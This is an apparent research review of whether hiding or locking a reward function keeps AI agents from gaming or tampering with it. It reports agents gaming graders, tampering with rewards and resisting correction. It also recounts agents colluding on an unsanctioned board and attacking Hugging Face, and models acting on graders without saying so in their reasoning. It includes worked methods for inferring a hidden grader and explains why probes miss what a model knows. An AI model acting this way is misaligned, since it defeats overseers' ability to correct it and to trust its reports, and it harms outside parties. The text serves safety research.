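Later results were mixed. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) found that adversarial methods were effective against attempts to infer hidden attributes and often gave the best compromise between hiding and accuracy. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) presented a "de-censoring" attack that significantly improved guesses about attributes that adversarial training was supposed to have removed. The improvement was smaller for a different kind of censoring that also made the network discard more of its input. The paper concluded that censoring can't suppress sensitive information that a network has learned unintentionally.

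These experiments used fixed collections of text, images and records. It is harder to hide information from an agent, because it can look for what its training removed, for instance by opening files and running the grader. The designers also have to name the hidden variable and give the adversary correct examples of it. This is simple for a variable such as race, but it is unclear what the label would be for "how the reward is generated".

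A deeper difficulty is that the main task and the hidden variable may be almost the same thing. *Trade-offs and Guarantees* proves a limit on how well a representation can combine accuracy with concealment. In the extreme case, where the hidden variable always equals the answer to the main task, any representation that gives the right answer also reveals the variable. Reinforcement learning comes close to this case, since it trains an agent to do what the grader rewards. A coding agent that has learned to return "no" for 1900 has learned something about the tests, and blinding it to that would make it worse at leap years. Blinding therefore looks more plausible for narrow facts that don't help with honest work, such as where the results file is or which four years the developer chose.

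### What concealment costs

Yampolskiy's remaining objection is that a system may be less capable without access to its reward function than with it. He states this in a single sentence, but there is a good argument for it. An ideal planner that is free to ignore a piece of information can't do worse, on average and by its own objective, for having it. How much capability the system loses depends on how much the reward function adds to its other instructions. Suppose the request for a leap-year function doesn't specify the form of the answer, and the hidden tests expect the word "yes" where the agent's function returns the number 1. The agent could get every year right and score zero. The developer can fix this by writing a better request, which is easy for a leap-year function but hard for a large program.

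The loss could be greater for a system that modifies itself. Omohundro argues that a system which expects its future versions to make further changes "had better make very clear what those present goals are", because otherwise it can't ensure that the changes will serve those goals. If its objective were hidden from it, such a system would have to submit each change for scoring and wait for the result. Developers may well accept this limit, since it would let them check every change.

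Hiding the grader from the agent alone doesn't directly reduce what overseers can see, provided they keep their own access. Blinding also leaves the grader readable to people, but it can make the agent harder to inspect. To check whether a model has learned where its score is stored, an overseer could train a small network, called a probe, to look for that information in the model's representations. Blinding trains the model to defeat this kind of network. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, the network that the model was trained to defeat could not find the information, but a new one could still extract it. After blinding, a negative result from a probe is therefore weaker evidence that the model doesn't know where its score is stored. Reading the model's written reasoning may not resolve the uncertainty either, since *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* found that this kind of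 monitoring can miss hacks in the code, even when nobody has trained the model to conceal them.

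## Whether an agent can work out a hidden reward function

The case for hiding a reward function depends on developers being able to keep the reward process secret for as long as they use the agent. Scores that are useful for training always reveal something about what the grader rewards. But an agent can learn what earns a high score without learning how the grader computes that score or where the computer stores it. An agent that knows only what scores well can game the reward function but can't deliberately tamper with it.

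### Working backwards from scores

Suppose a grader looks at three features of a coding agent's submission: whether it includes a description of the code (f₁), whether it passes the tests (f₂), and whether it runs over a time limit (f₃). Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃

The agent knows the features and the form of the sum, but not the weights. It makes three submissions.

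| Submission | Features (f₁, f₂, f₃) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: description only | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| B: description and passing code | (1, 1, 0) | 5 |
| C: passing code that runs too long | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |

A gives w₁ = 2. B gives w₁ + w₂ = 5, so w₂ = 3. C gives w₂ + w₃ = 2, so w₃ = −1. The agent can then predict scores for work it has never submitted. For example, a submission with all three features would score 4. No submission would score higher than B.

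Three scores are enough here because the submissions vary the features independently. In general, an agent needs as many linearly independent feature vectors as there are unknown weights. If it included a description exactly when its code passed, it could learn that the two together are worth 5 points but not how many each is worth.

An agent can't tell from these weights what mechanism produces the scores. The same scores could come from a script in the agent's own folder, a program on a distant server, or a person with a checklist. If the agent knows the weights, it can game the grader by adding a meaningless description to gain two points. To change w₁ from 2 to 200, it would also have to know where the developer keeps the weights and be able to edit them.

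A language model can learn through training what scores well, without doing this algebra. It may start to write descriptions without representing the number 2 anywhere.

### Noise, sparse scores and non-linear graders

Real graders are harder to work out than this one. Human reviewers and model graders, for example, may give the same work different scores on different days. Suppose each score in the example contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The agent estimates w₃ by taking C's score, subtracting B's and adding A's, so the three errors combine into one with a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7, which is larger than w₃ itself. If the agent submits each version 100 times and averages the scores, that standard deviation falls to about 0.17, so random noise slows the agent down but doesn't hide the weight for long.

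Averaging doesn't remove a consistent error, such as a reviewer's preference for long answers. The agent learns this preference, like anything else that raises its score, so the grader's flaws get into its behaviour even when it has never seen the grader.

Sparse scores reveal less about the reward function. Suppose the grader returns 1 if the weighted sum is at least 5, and 0 otherwise. Submissions A, B and C now score 0, 1 and 0. Weights of 1, 6 and −2 would produce the same results, but they differ from the true weights on whether passing code needs a description. The agent can't tell which set is right, but it can still get full marks every time by resubmitting B.

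Sparse scores protect a grader best before the agent has found anything that passes. If a pass requires one exact combination of 20 yes-or-no features, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possibilities, and each failure rules out only one. Such a grader would also be very hard to train with, because an agent trying to do the task properly would get no more guidance than one trying to cheat.

In a non-linear grader, one feature's effect on the score can depend on the other features. A grader could give A, B and C the same scores of 2, 5 and 2 but give 0 to a submission with all three features, where the weighted sum predicts 4. An agent that could assume nothing about the formula would have to try all eight combinations of features to be sure of it. Neural reward models are non-linear and take far more complicated inputs, so an agent is unlikely to reconstruct one exactly from its scores. But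 an agent can exploit a reward model without reconstructing it exactly, as the Atari agents trained against a frozen reward model did.

### Many reward functions with the same best policy

Different reward functions can have the same best policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Doubling the weights in the example to 4, 6 and −2 changes every score, but B still scores highest.

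In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a much larger family of such functions in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They were studying reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards to help an agent learn faster. Shaping can go wrong, as in an earlier experiment where a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because it received a bonus for moving towards its destination and no penalty for moving away.

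Their solution starts with a potential, Φ, which gives each state a number. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. Over a whole episode, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, after discounting, and cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total extra reward is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent's choices can't affect that amount, so they can't affect which policy is best. With γ = 1, a cyclist that rides in a circle gives back on the way out whatever it gained on the way in.

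The leap-year task could use the same method. The original reward is 1 for a correct function and 0 otherwise. A shaped version, with γ = 1 and a potential of 0.4 for having a draft, gives 0.4 when the agent writes a draft, then adds 0.6 if the finished function is correct or subtracts 0.4 if it is wrong. The total reward is still 1 for a correct function and 0 for a wrong one. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any extra reward without this form can change the best policy in some environment.

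An agent that sees only total scores can't tell the two versions apart, but it can maximise both, so it can exploit a reward function it hasn't fully identified. A person trying to infer the reward function from the agent's behaviour faces the same ambiguity. This may be a bigger problem for the person, who wants to know which function the developer used, than for the agent, which only needs a policy that scores well.

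### Cohen's argument about the source of reward

In the cases so far, the agent could learn what earns reward without learning anything about the mechanism that provides it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced enough agent would also reason about the mechanism. If people send it a large reward because they like something about the world, it may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that".

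In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment. In it, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is, which removes the problem of measuring what people want. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

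The agent has to work out from experience what determines its reward. One hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box. Cohen calls this the distal model because the box is far from the agent's own computation. Another hypothesis, which he calls the proximal model, is that the reward equals the number the camera records. Both fit all the past data as long as nothing has come between the camera and the box.

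The agent can test these hypotheses by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis. No similar test could support that hypothesis, because the box can affect the reward only through the camera. The agent could also interfere with something closer to itself, such as the wire from the camera, but the result would again favour the hypothesis that reward depends on the part of the channel nearer the agent. If the agent then tries to maximise the number in the camera's view, its best plan is to take control of that view and prevent anyone from interfering.

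The test does not require the agent to read any code. Hiding the source code of the digit-reading program would therefore not prevent it.

The argument depends on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it tests a hypothesis when the answer is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming presumption in favour of the box hypothesis.
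4. Experiments are cheap compared with the reward at stake.
5. Some course of action available to the agent would give it secure control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents, such as the people trying to stop it, if winning is possible.

Cohen points out that a chess program would not meet the conditions. "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that simulates a chess game, and it is hard to see how moving pawns could test which one is true. An agent that cares only about the next few rewards would also have little reason to give any up to run experiments. Cohen has designed an agent to violate the assumption about rational planning, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

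Concealment could help make some of these assumptions false. An agent with no information about computers or cameras is less likely to think of the camera hypothesis, and one with few actions may have no easy way to test it. This works best for narrow systems. Cohen argues that general-purpose agents have to understand computers and cameras anyway to do their work, so the camera hypothesis adds little to what they already know. He mentions that developers might make the hypothesis less attractive by pressing a button to mark some rewards as invalid, since the hypothesis would then have to account for the button too. He would like to see research on whether this could work.

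### Objections to the argument

The main published objection is that reinforcement learning doesn't make an agent want reward. The interviewers raise Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target* and a follow-up by another writer, and compare training to dog breeding. A breeder who picks the best dog from each litter ends up with dogs that are good at a task, but the dogs never learn about the selection. Training might likewise favour models that do well without making them care about the score.

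Cohen replies that an agent faced with a long series of unfamiliar video games has to discover what counts as success in each one. It must therefore treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. He also doubts that any agent could become far better than people at maximising reward without trying to. This is a reasonable argument that very capable agents will model where their scores come from, but a weaker argument that they will pursue the score at the expense of the task. A person can know that a drug would be intensely pleasant and still refuse it, and an agent might treat its reward channel the same way.

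Evolution offers a possible counterexample. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet most people don't plan their lives around doing so. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and acts only on lives people have lived, so it has had little time to adapt human behaviour to new ways of passing on genes, such as sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could also test an agent in imagined situations and remove tendencies that lose reward there. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how well future algorithms will work.

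The argument also doesn't fully apply to current language models. They usually receive scores after they finish a task, and those scores then change their weights, so a model can't hold up the paper and watch its reward change. Cohen would look for another observation that plays the same role. For example, an assistant that treats a user's "perfect, that's great" as evidence of success could try to get that message without doing the work.

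An agent that wants control of its reward must also be able to get it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites the argument as showing that reward tampering combined with self-preservation is the optimal way to maximise reward, "if feasible". Cohen co-authored that paper, so the citation is not independent support. He accepts that agents as advanced as the argument requires could be decades away, but thinks this unlikely.

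### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were much less capable than the ones Cohen describes, but they did investigate where their scores came from. On July 8, OpenAI began experiments with tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board by July 13, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

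OpenAI had unintentionally given impossible tasks to most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat. Because these agents could not pass honestly, they looked for a general way to fool the scorer. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face would help them understand how the scorer worked. Finding legitimate solutions seems to have mattered less, since many were already confident that their tasks had none.

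The scorer's code was hidden, but the agents had read the paper about the benchmark and wrongly inferred from it that the scorer would check whether they had reached their answers in the intended way. They did extensive research on how to get past this nonexistent check. They also attacked another company to find out more, but the attack produced little that would have helped them trick the scorer. The concealment partly worked in that narrow sense, but it did not prevent the attack.

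Showing the agents the scorer might have removed this reason for the attack, but they would also have learned that they could submit answers reached in unintended ways. Giving them tasks they could complete would have removed much of the motive without either risk.

The investigators, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent only six days in total at OpenAI and worked from data that OpenAI supplied, including more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way, and the investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's separate report. Their account of the motive rests on the agents' messages and written reasoning, which are good evidence but may be incomplete.

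### Models that reason about hidden graders

Some training appears to make models think more about their graders. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published on a research site run by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and newer models. They define "metagaming" as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, such as how someone will grade the answer. Metagaming increased during parts of o3's reinforcement learning aimed at improving its capabilities, both in games and in evaluations of capabilities and alignment.

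Such reasoning can be harmless. A programmer who wonders which cases a hidden test might cover may write better code. To find out when a model puts the grader ahead of the people it works for, researchers need to know how it would behave if it believed the grader rewarded something those people didn't want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this by giving two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents that swapped these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The researchers used training to instil the beliefs because a model might disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt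 or recognise it as a test.

A version of o3 from late in its reinforcement learning broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Neither version had received safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

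The researchers also tested preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 coding evaluations. On average, o3 sided with the grader more often as training went on, though the trend's strength varied between evaluations. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the effect changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more responsive to any document about preferences.

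Højmark and colleagues found that training a model to hack its rewards strengthened the effect. Another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 points after it.

In these experiments, the researchers gave the models deliberately false beliefs about the grader. The experiments therefore measure what models do with such beliefs, not how well they can discover a hidden grader's preferences. A model that reasons about a grader it can't see may guess wrong, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did, and then act on that guess.

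Developers can't rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal such a guess. In evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 versions wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, and that its reasoning often doesn't match its final action. In one of their hand-picked examples, a model found a hidden grading file in its workspace and added irrelevant code because the file checked for it. Because the developer had left the grader where the model could read it, the model didn't have to infer the objective from scores.

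## Whether an agent that can read its reward function would rewrite it

An AI that can read the code that computes its reward can see which line to change, and with write access it can make the change. Whether it has a motive to do so depends on how it compares its options, particularly whether it judges the future after a rewrite by its current reward function or by the new one.

### Why an agent would protect its goal

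Omohundro argues that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would try to keep its utility function unchanged. He imagines an agent that loves books and a malicious arsonist who gives it the goal of burning them. After the change, the agent would work against everything it had valued. An agent that foresees this has a reason to refuse, because it still loves books when it makes the decision. Yampolskiy quotes a human version of the argument from Yudkowsky, in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want to kill anyone, so he refuses the pill if he knows what it does.

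The same reasoning applies to a machine that can locate its own stored score. Yampolskiy quotes Omohundro's description of a chess machine whose utility is the number of games it will win, and which keeps a running count of its wins in memory. Before changing its code, the machine uses its model of the world to predict what a version of itself that simply raised the count would do. That version would spend its time on the counter and win fewer games, so the machine rejects the change. Yampolskiy also quotes a similar point that Daniel Dewey made in 2011 about agents that apply a utility function, U, to their whole history of observations and actions. Such an agent could alter U, but it chooses its actions using the present U, under which the alteration would probably score badly.

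*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) turns this argument into a rule for a program that can rewrite itself. The initial program contains a problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, the environment and the utility function. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now would yield more utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite. The machine can rewrite any part of its code, including the proof searcher. It can even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. It needs access to its own code and utility function to apply this rule, because its proofs use descriptions of both as premises.

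The rule preserves a goal whether it was chosen well or badly. Schmidhuber's standard utility function is the expected sum of the rewards the machine receives as inputs. A machine with this function has no reason to rewrite it, but may have a reason to take control of those inputs. He also writes that a machine rewarded for endlessly repeating one action that activates a pleasure centre may delete most of its slower software, including the proof searcher.

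### Three agents with the same opportunity

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when the goal-preservation argument holds. At each step t, their agents choose an ordinary action and the utility function uₜ₊₁ they will use at the next step. An agent keeps its current function by choosing uₜ₊₁ = uₜ. A utility function gives each history of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ reduces the weight of later scores.

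They compare three agents that differ only in how they calculate an action's value. In the formulas below, hₖ is the history up to step k, and each sum runs over k = t, t+1, t+2 and so on. E_same is the expected value if the agent's present policy keeps choosing its actions. E_new is the expected value if each rewrite also changes how the agent chooses its actions.

- The hedonistic agent maximises E_same[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ)]. It scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
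- The ignorant agent maximises E_same[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ)]. It scores every step with its current function, but overlooks the effect of a rewrite on its later choices.
- The realistic agent maximises E_new[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ)]. It scores every step with its current function and foresees that a rewrite will change what it does.

Suppose an agent has ten steps left and weighs them equally. Its current reward function gives 0.6 per step for honest work and 0 for idling. Before it starts, the agent can rewrite the function to give 1 per step for idling, and it would then idle.

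| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 1 = 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0 = 0 | Keeps the function |

The ignorant agent calculates a score of 6 whether or not it makes the rewrite, because it expects to go on working whatever happens to its utility function. If it makes the rewrite, it will idle and score 0 by its original function. The realistic agent predicts this. It would still install a patch that made its code faster and raised the score for honest work to 0.7 per step, because its expected total would rise from 6 to 7.

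Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. Installing a function that returns 1 for everything is always optimal for a hedonistic agent, since no plan can score higher. An ignorant agent assigns the same value to a plan whichever modification the plan includes. A realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will only turn itself into versions that still act optimally by its original function. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one optimal policy makes no modifications, which leaves open the possibility that an equally good policy might make harmful ones.

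Their example is a general-purpose agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that resets its utility function to a constant 1. The hedonistic agent sends the command, and from then on needs only to prevent anyone from changing the function back. At worst, it becomes what they call a "survival agent", which cares only about staying in operation and may be hard to stop. The realistic agent can know about the same bug and still play chess, because a version of itself that was satisfied with every move would win fewer games.

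This strongly supports the view that access alone doesn't create a motive to rewrite, though the proofs rely on generous assumptions. The agents know exactly what each modification would do, and neither their utility functions nor their predictions about the environment depend on which modifications they have made. The results also cover only changes to the utility function. A realistic chess agent whose utility is the reward it receives might leave that function alone and instead alter the chess program to report a win.

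### Planning with the present reward function

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in 2019, Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to agents whose reward function can change while they work. Θₜ again stands for the reward function's parameters at step t. At step k, a standard agent plans to maximise

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

where the sum runs over the later steps and Sₜ is the state of the environment. It expects the reward function in force at each step to score the state at that step. Under "current-RF optimization" (RF stands for reward function), the agent instead maximises

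Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

The only difference is the subscript. The agent now scores every future state with the parameters it has when it plans. Those parameters are already set when it chooses an action, so no action can raise its score by changing them. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine.

In the causal diagram for a standard agent, tampering can increase reward through the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, where the agent's first action changes the reward function at step 2 and so changes the reward at that step. Current-RF optimisation removes the arrow from Θ₂ to the rewards the agent plans for at step 1, because the reward function at step 1, Θ₁, now determines all of them.

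A longer path, A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, may remain. The changed parameters alter the agent's next action, which alters the state, and the original parameters score that state. An agent whose parameters change may therefore undo its own work, for example by pushing rocks into a goal area and later taking them out to make room for diamonds. Economists and AI researchers call such behaviour time-inconsistent. A "TI-considering" agent accounts for the longer path when it plans, as the realistic agent does. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as though it will choose all its future actions by its present reward function, which is in effect the ignorant agent's formula.

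Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid world in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want diamonds, so the right values are +1 for Θ_diamond and −1 for Θ_rock, but the agent starts with them swapped by mistake. If it walks past a user standing on one of the squares, the user corrects both values. Stepping on either of two other squares flips the corresponding value between −1 and +1.

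| Agent | Path through the next reward function | Best plan in the grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ | Set both values to +1, then collect rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃ | Avoid the user and the switches, and collect rocks |
| TI-ignoring | None | Leave the switches alone, don't avoid the user, and collect diamonds after the correction |

With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, the standard agent's altered reward function gives a reward of 2, while the original and corrected functions both give 0. The TI-considering agent gains nothing by raising Θ_diamond, because its current reward function gives negative reward for a diamond in the goal area.

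This remedy needs access to the reward function, which concealment can take away. To compare two plans, a current-RF agent has to apply its present function to the states it predicts. An agent that sees only its scores can't do this directly. It can learn to predict future scores, but those can include high scores from a tampered function. It could instead reconstruct the function from past scores and plan with the reconstruction, but any error in the reconstruction would become an error in its goal.

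The agent may not need to read the source code if it can call the function on any state it likes, as Garcia's oblivious agent does with a utility function it can't examine. It doesn't need write access either, so a developer can lock the function and still build an agent that plans with it. Everitt and colleagues mention isolating or encrypting the reward process as another way to prevent tampering, but they don't expect such barriers to keep working as agents become more capable. Omohundro made a similar prediction about locked hardware.

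An agent that plans with its current reward function can still feed that function false information. For example, a hypothetical self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Its reward function is unchanged, but the input is wrong. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, proposes defining an agent's goals over its model of the world instead of its raw observations. He compares this to his own reason for not taking methamphetamine. He predicts from his model of the world that addiction would stop him caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about both now.

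Everitt and colleagues build on this proposal by having the reward function score the agent's beliefs. A car that knows its GPS reading is false doesn't believe it has arrived, so it gets no reward for the reading. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can game the function by entering a belief state that the function misreads.

### Agents that resist correction

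An agent that protects its reward function from tampering may also prevent its designers from changing it. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) points out that agents with most kinds of values would act to prevent any further update to those values. It adds that the problem is worse for an agent that learns its values while it operates, because its current values guide its everyday actions and it has many chances to influence which values it acquires.

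Suppose the developers of the ten-step agent realise they have set it the wrong work and plan to install a new reward function. The new function would lead the agent to do other work, which earns 0.2 per step under its present function, compared with 0.6 for its present work. The agent could spend one step disabling the update. A realistic, or TI-considering, agent expects 10 × 0.2 = 2 if it allows the update and 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 if it blocks it, so it chooses to block. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if the update won't change its behaviour. It expects 10 × 0.6 = 6 if it does nothing and 5.4 if it spends a step on blocking, so it does nothing.

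Indifference also has drawbacks. A TI-ignoring agent wouldn't act to prevent a software fault from corrupting its reward function. It also wouldn't protect the update channel, so if the quickest way to finish a task disabled that channel, the agent would have no reason to choose another way. In the 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues listed damage to itself as the ignorant agent's main risk. In their later work on reward tampering, they presented much the same disregard for future changes as a way to keep agents correctable. These judgements are compatible because the right choice depends on whether accidents or mistaken designers are the greater danger.

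The rule "judge by your present function" causes trouble for agents that are still learning what people want. A LessWrong post, *Value learners and wireheading*, gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't know whether its customer is at home or at work. The drone gives equal weight to a utility function for each place. Suppose a correct delivery scores 1, and the drone can find out where the customer is for a penalty of 0.1. By its present mixture of functions, a delivery to either place scores 0.5, so finding out first would only reduce the total to 0.4. By the function it will have after finding out, the total is 0.9. To behave sensibly, this drone has to judge by its future function, but judging that way is what led the hedonistic agent to rewrite its goal.

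The conflict disappears if the drone treats the customer's location as a fixed fact that it doesn't know yet. Its goal is then always to deliver the sandwich to the right place, and finding out where that is helps it do so. Everitt and colleagues call the corresponding design "direct learning", in which the agent tries to maximise the reward function its users intend and treats what they tell it as evidence about that function. In the grid world, a direct learning agent that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible.

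It will still ignore a correction that it wrongly considers uninformative, and it could interrogate people by force to get evidence. A related agent uses the reward function that users would have chosen if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. That agent may ignore a real correction that users would not have made under that policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest that designers could make a learning agent indifferent to changes in its learning process, so that people could switch the learning off if it went wrong.

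### The error-rate objection

Goal preservation requires the agent to predict correctly what a rewrite would do. Yampolskiy objects that no real agent can always do this. Gandhi knows what the pill does, but a real agent may find an unlabeled pill. Yampolskiy considers it superhuman to be right about the effects of a self-modification 99% of the time. Even with that accuracy, he concludes, a superintelligent machine would go astray as soon as someone turned it on, because he expects it to make trillions of decisions per second.

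If every decision carries an independent 1% risk of error, the chance of getting all n decisions right is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 decisions and less than 1% for 500. To have a 99% chance of getting a million decisions right, an agent would need an error rate no higher than about one in a hundred million.

However, Yampolskiy applies an error rate for self-modification to all of the machine's decisions, and very few of those need concern its own goals. Wrongly accepting a harmful change is also worse than wrongly rejecting a useful one, because the agent can lose its goal rather than just some performance. An agent can therefore reject every change it is unsure about, as Gandhi can leave an unlabelled pill alone. Schmidhuber's machine ignores any change that it can't prove useful, so it passes up many good changes to avoid bad ones. But Schmidhuber concedes that physical hardware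 makes errors, so a realistic version could prove only that a rewrite would probably help.

Hibbard also replies that an agent with an inaccurate model of the world will fail in simpler and more serious ways long before it wireheads. In his example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Such an agent is therefore less likely to survive long enough to corrupt its goal. But an agent can notice many ordinary mistakes and do better next time, whereas an agent that has replaced its goal no longer has a reason to restore the old one.

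The objection therefore still partly applies to agents that can edit their objective freely and often. The natural precaution is to remove write access, so that an agent that mistakenly decides to rewrite its reward function can't do so. Hiding the function could make matters worse, because an agent that can't tell what the function rewards is less able to predict what a change would do.

### Utility functions that other agents can see

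An agent that predicts perfectly and judges by its present function may still decide to change it. Omohundro allows three exceptions to his rule. He considers two unlikely to matter, a utility function that refers to its own stored form and one that takes up so much memory that deleting unused parts would be worthwhile. He finds the third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, more interesting. An agent in conflict with others might add to its utility function a desire for revenge even when taking it would leave the agent worse off, then show the function to a rival, who would be less likely to attack.

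Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this exception in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, a draft of the paper with the story of the paperclip-making AI. They say most such changes are likely to occur when the AI expects the change to leave it better off by its old utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

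In one of their examples, two agents have to agree on how to split $100, and both get nothing if they fail. Suppose one agent changes its utility function so that it finds any share below $80 intolerable. If the other agent can see this, it does better to accept $20 than to get nothing, so the first agent gets $30 more than it would from an even split. But if both agents make the same change, they can't agree and both get nothing.

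Promises work similarly. Suppose the AI promises to reward Alice if she cooperates. Once she has cooperated, rewarding her no longer benefits the AI, so she has no reason to believe the promise. If the AI visibly changes its utility function so that it strongly dislikes breaking its word, she can believe it. A realistic agent, judging by its original goal, can make this change because it foresees that Alice will respond in a way that serves that goal.

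Miller and colleagues also describe when an AI would have little motive to change its goal. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it would not need to persuade them. A reputation for honesty can partly substitute for a change of goal. The AI would do even better if it could convince others of a change it hadn't made. Other agents would know this and demand evidence that is hard to fake, which gives the AI a reason to make its code easier to read.

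The theoretical argument is convincing, but it is about who else can read the function and depends little on the agent's own read access. Hiding the function from rivals might weaken the agent's motive to rewrite it, although Miller and colleagues expect an AI's actions to reveal some of its values anyway. Locking the function would prevent a rewrite. If rivals could verify the lock, it could even help an honest AI win their trust, because they would not have to worry that it might later change its goal.

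### Whether trained models resemble these agents

The theory describes agents that plan with an explicit utility or reward function. Everitt and colleagues state that they deal only with "outer alignment", which concerns the process that trains a model, not what the trained model goes on to pursue. A language model has no line of code where a developer could replace Θₜ with Θₖ. Its developers can choose the reward function for training, but they can't simply decide that the finished model will be realistic instead of hedonistic.

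Simple programs fit the theory even less well. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) calls it "a major mistake" to conclude from Omohundro's argument that even simple chess algorithms are potentially dangerous. A program that searches through chess moves and has no model of its own code can't consider rewriting that code, whatever its goal. But Omohundro makes his claim about systems powerful enough to predict the effects of changing themselves. He accepts that their goals may at first be implicit in an algorithm, and expects them to make those goals explicit before they change anything. This prediction about future systems gives little guidance about a model whose goals are a disorganized set of habits from training.

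Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that versions of the SARSA learning algorithm may be naturally TI-considering. SARSA estimates an action's value from what the agent actually does next, so its estimates can reflect how a changed reward function affects later behaviour. Q-learning, a related method, bases its estimates on the agent next taking whichever action currently looks best, so it may be naturally TI-ignoring. If so, a developer's choice of training method could unintentionally affect whether an agent resists correction.

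A coding agent's test file is also separate from its learned objective. Replacing the tests does not advance the goal of writing correct code, but it does advance the goal of getting a high score, and a model trained into that second goal can replace them without changing its own values. Miller and colleagues interpret wireheading in this way. When an AI that seemed to pursue X raises an internal counter instead, they conclude that its designers were mistaken about its goal, which was the number in the counter all along.

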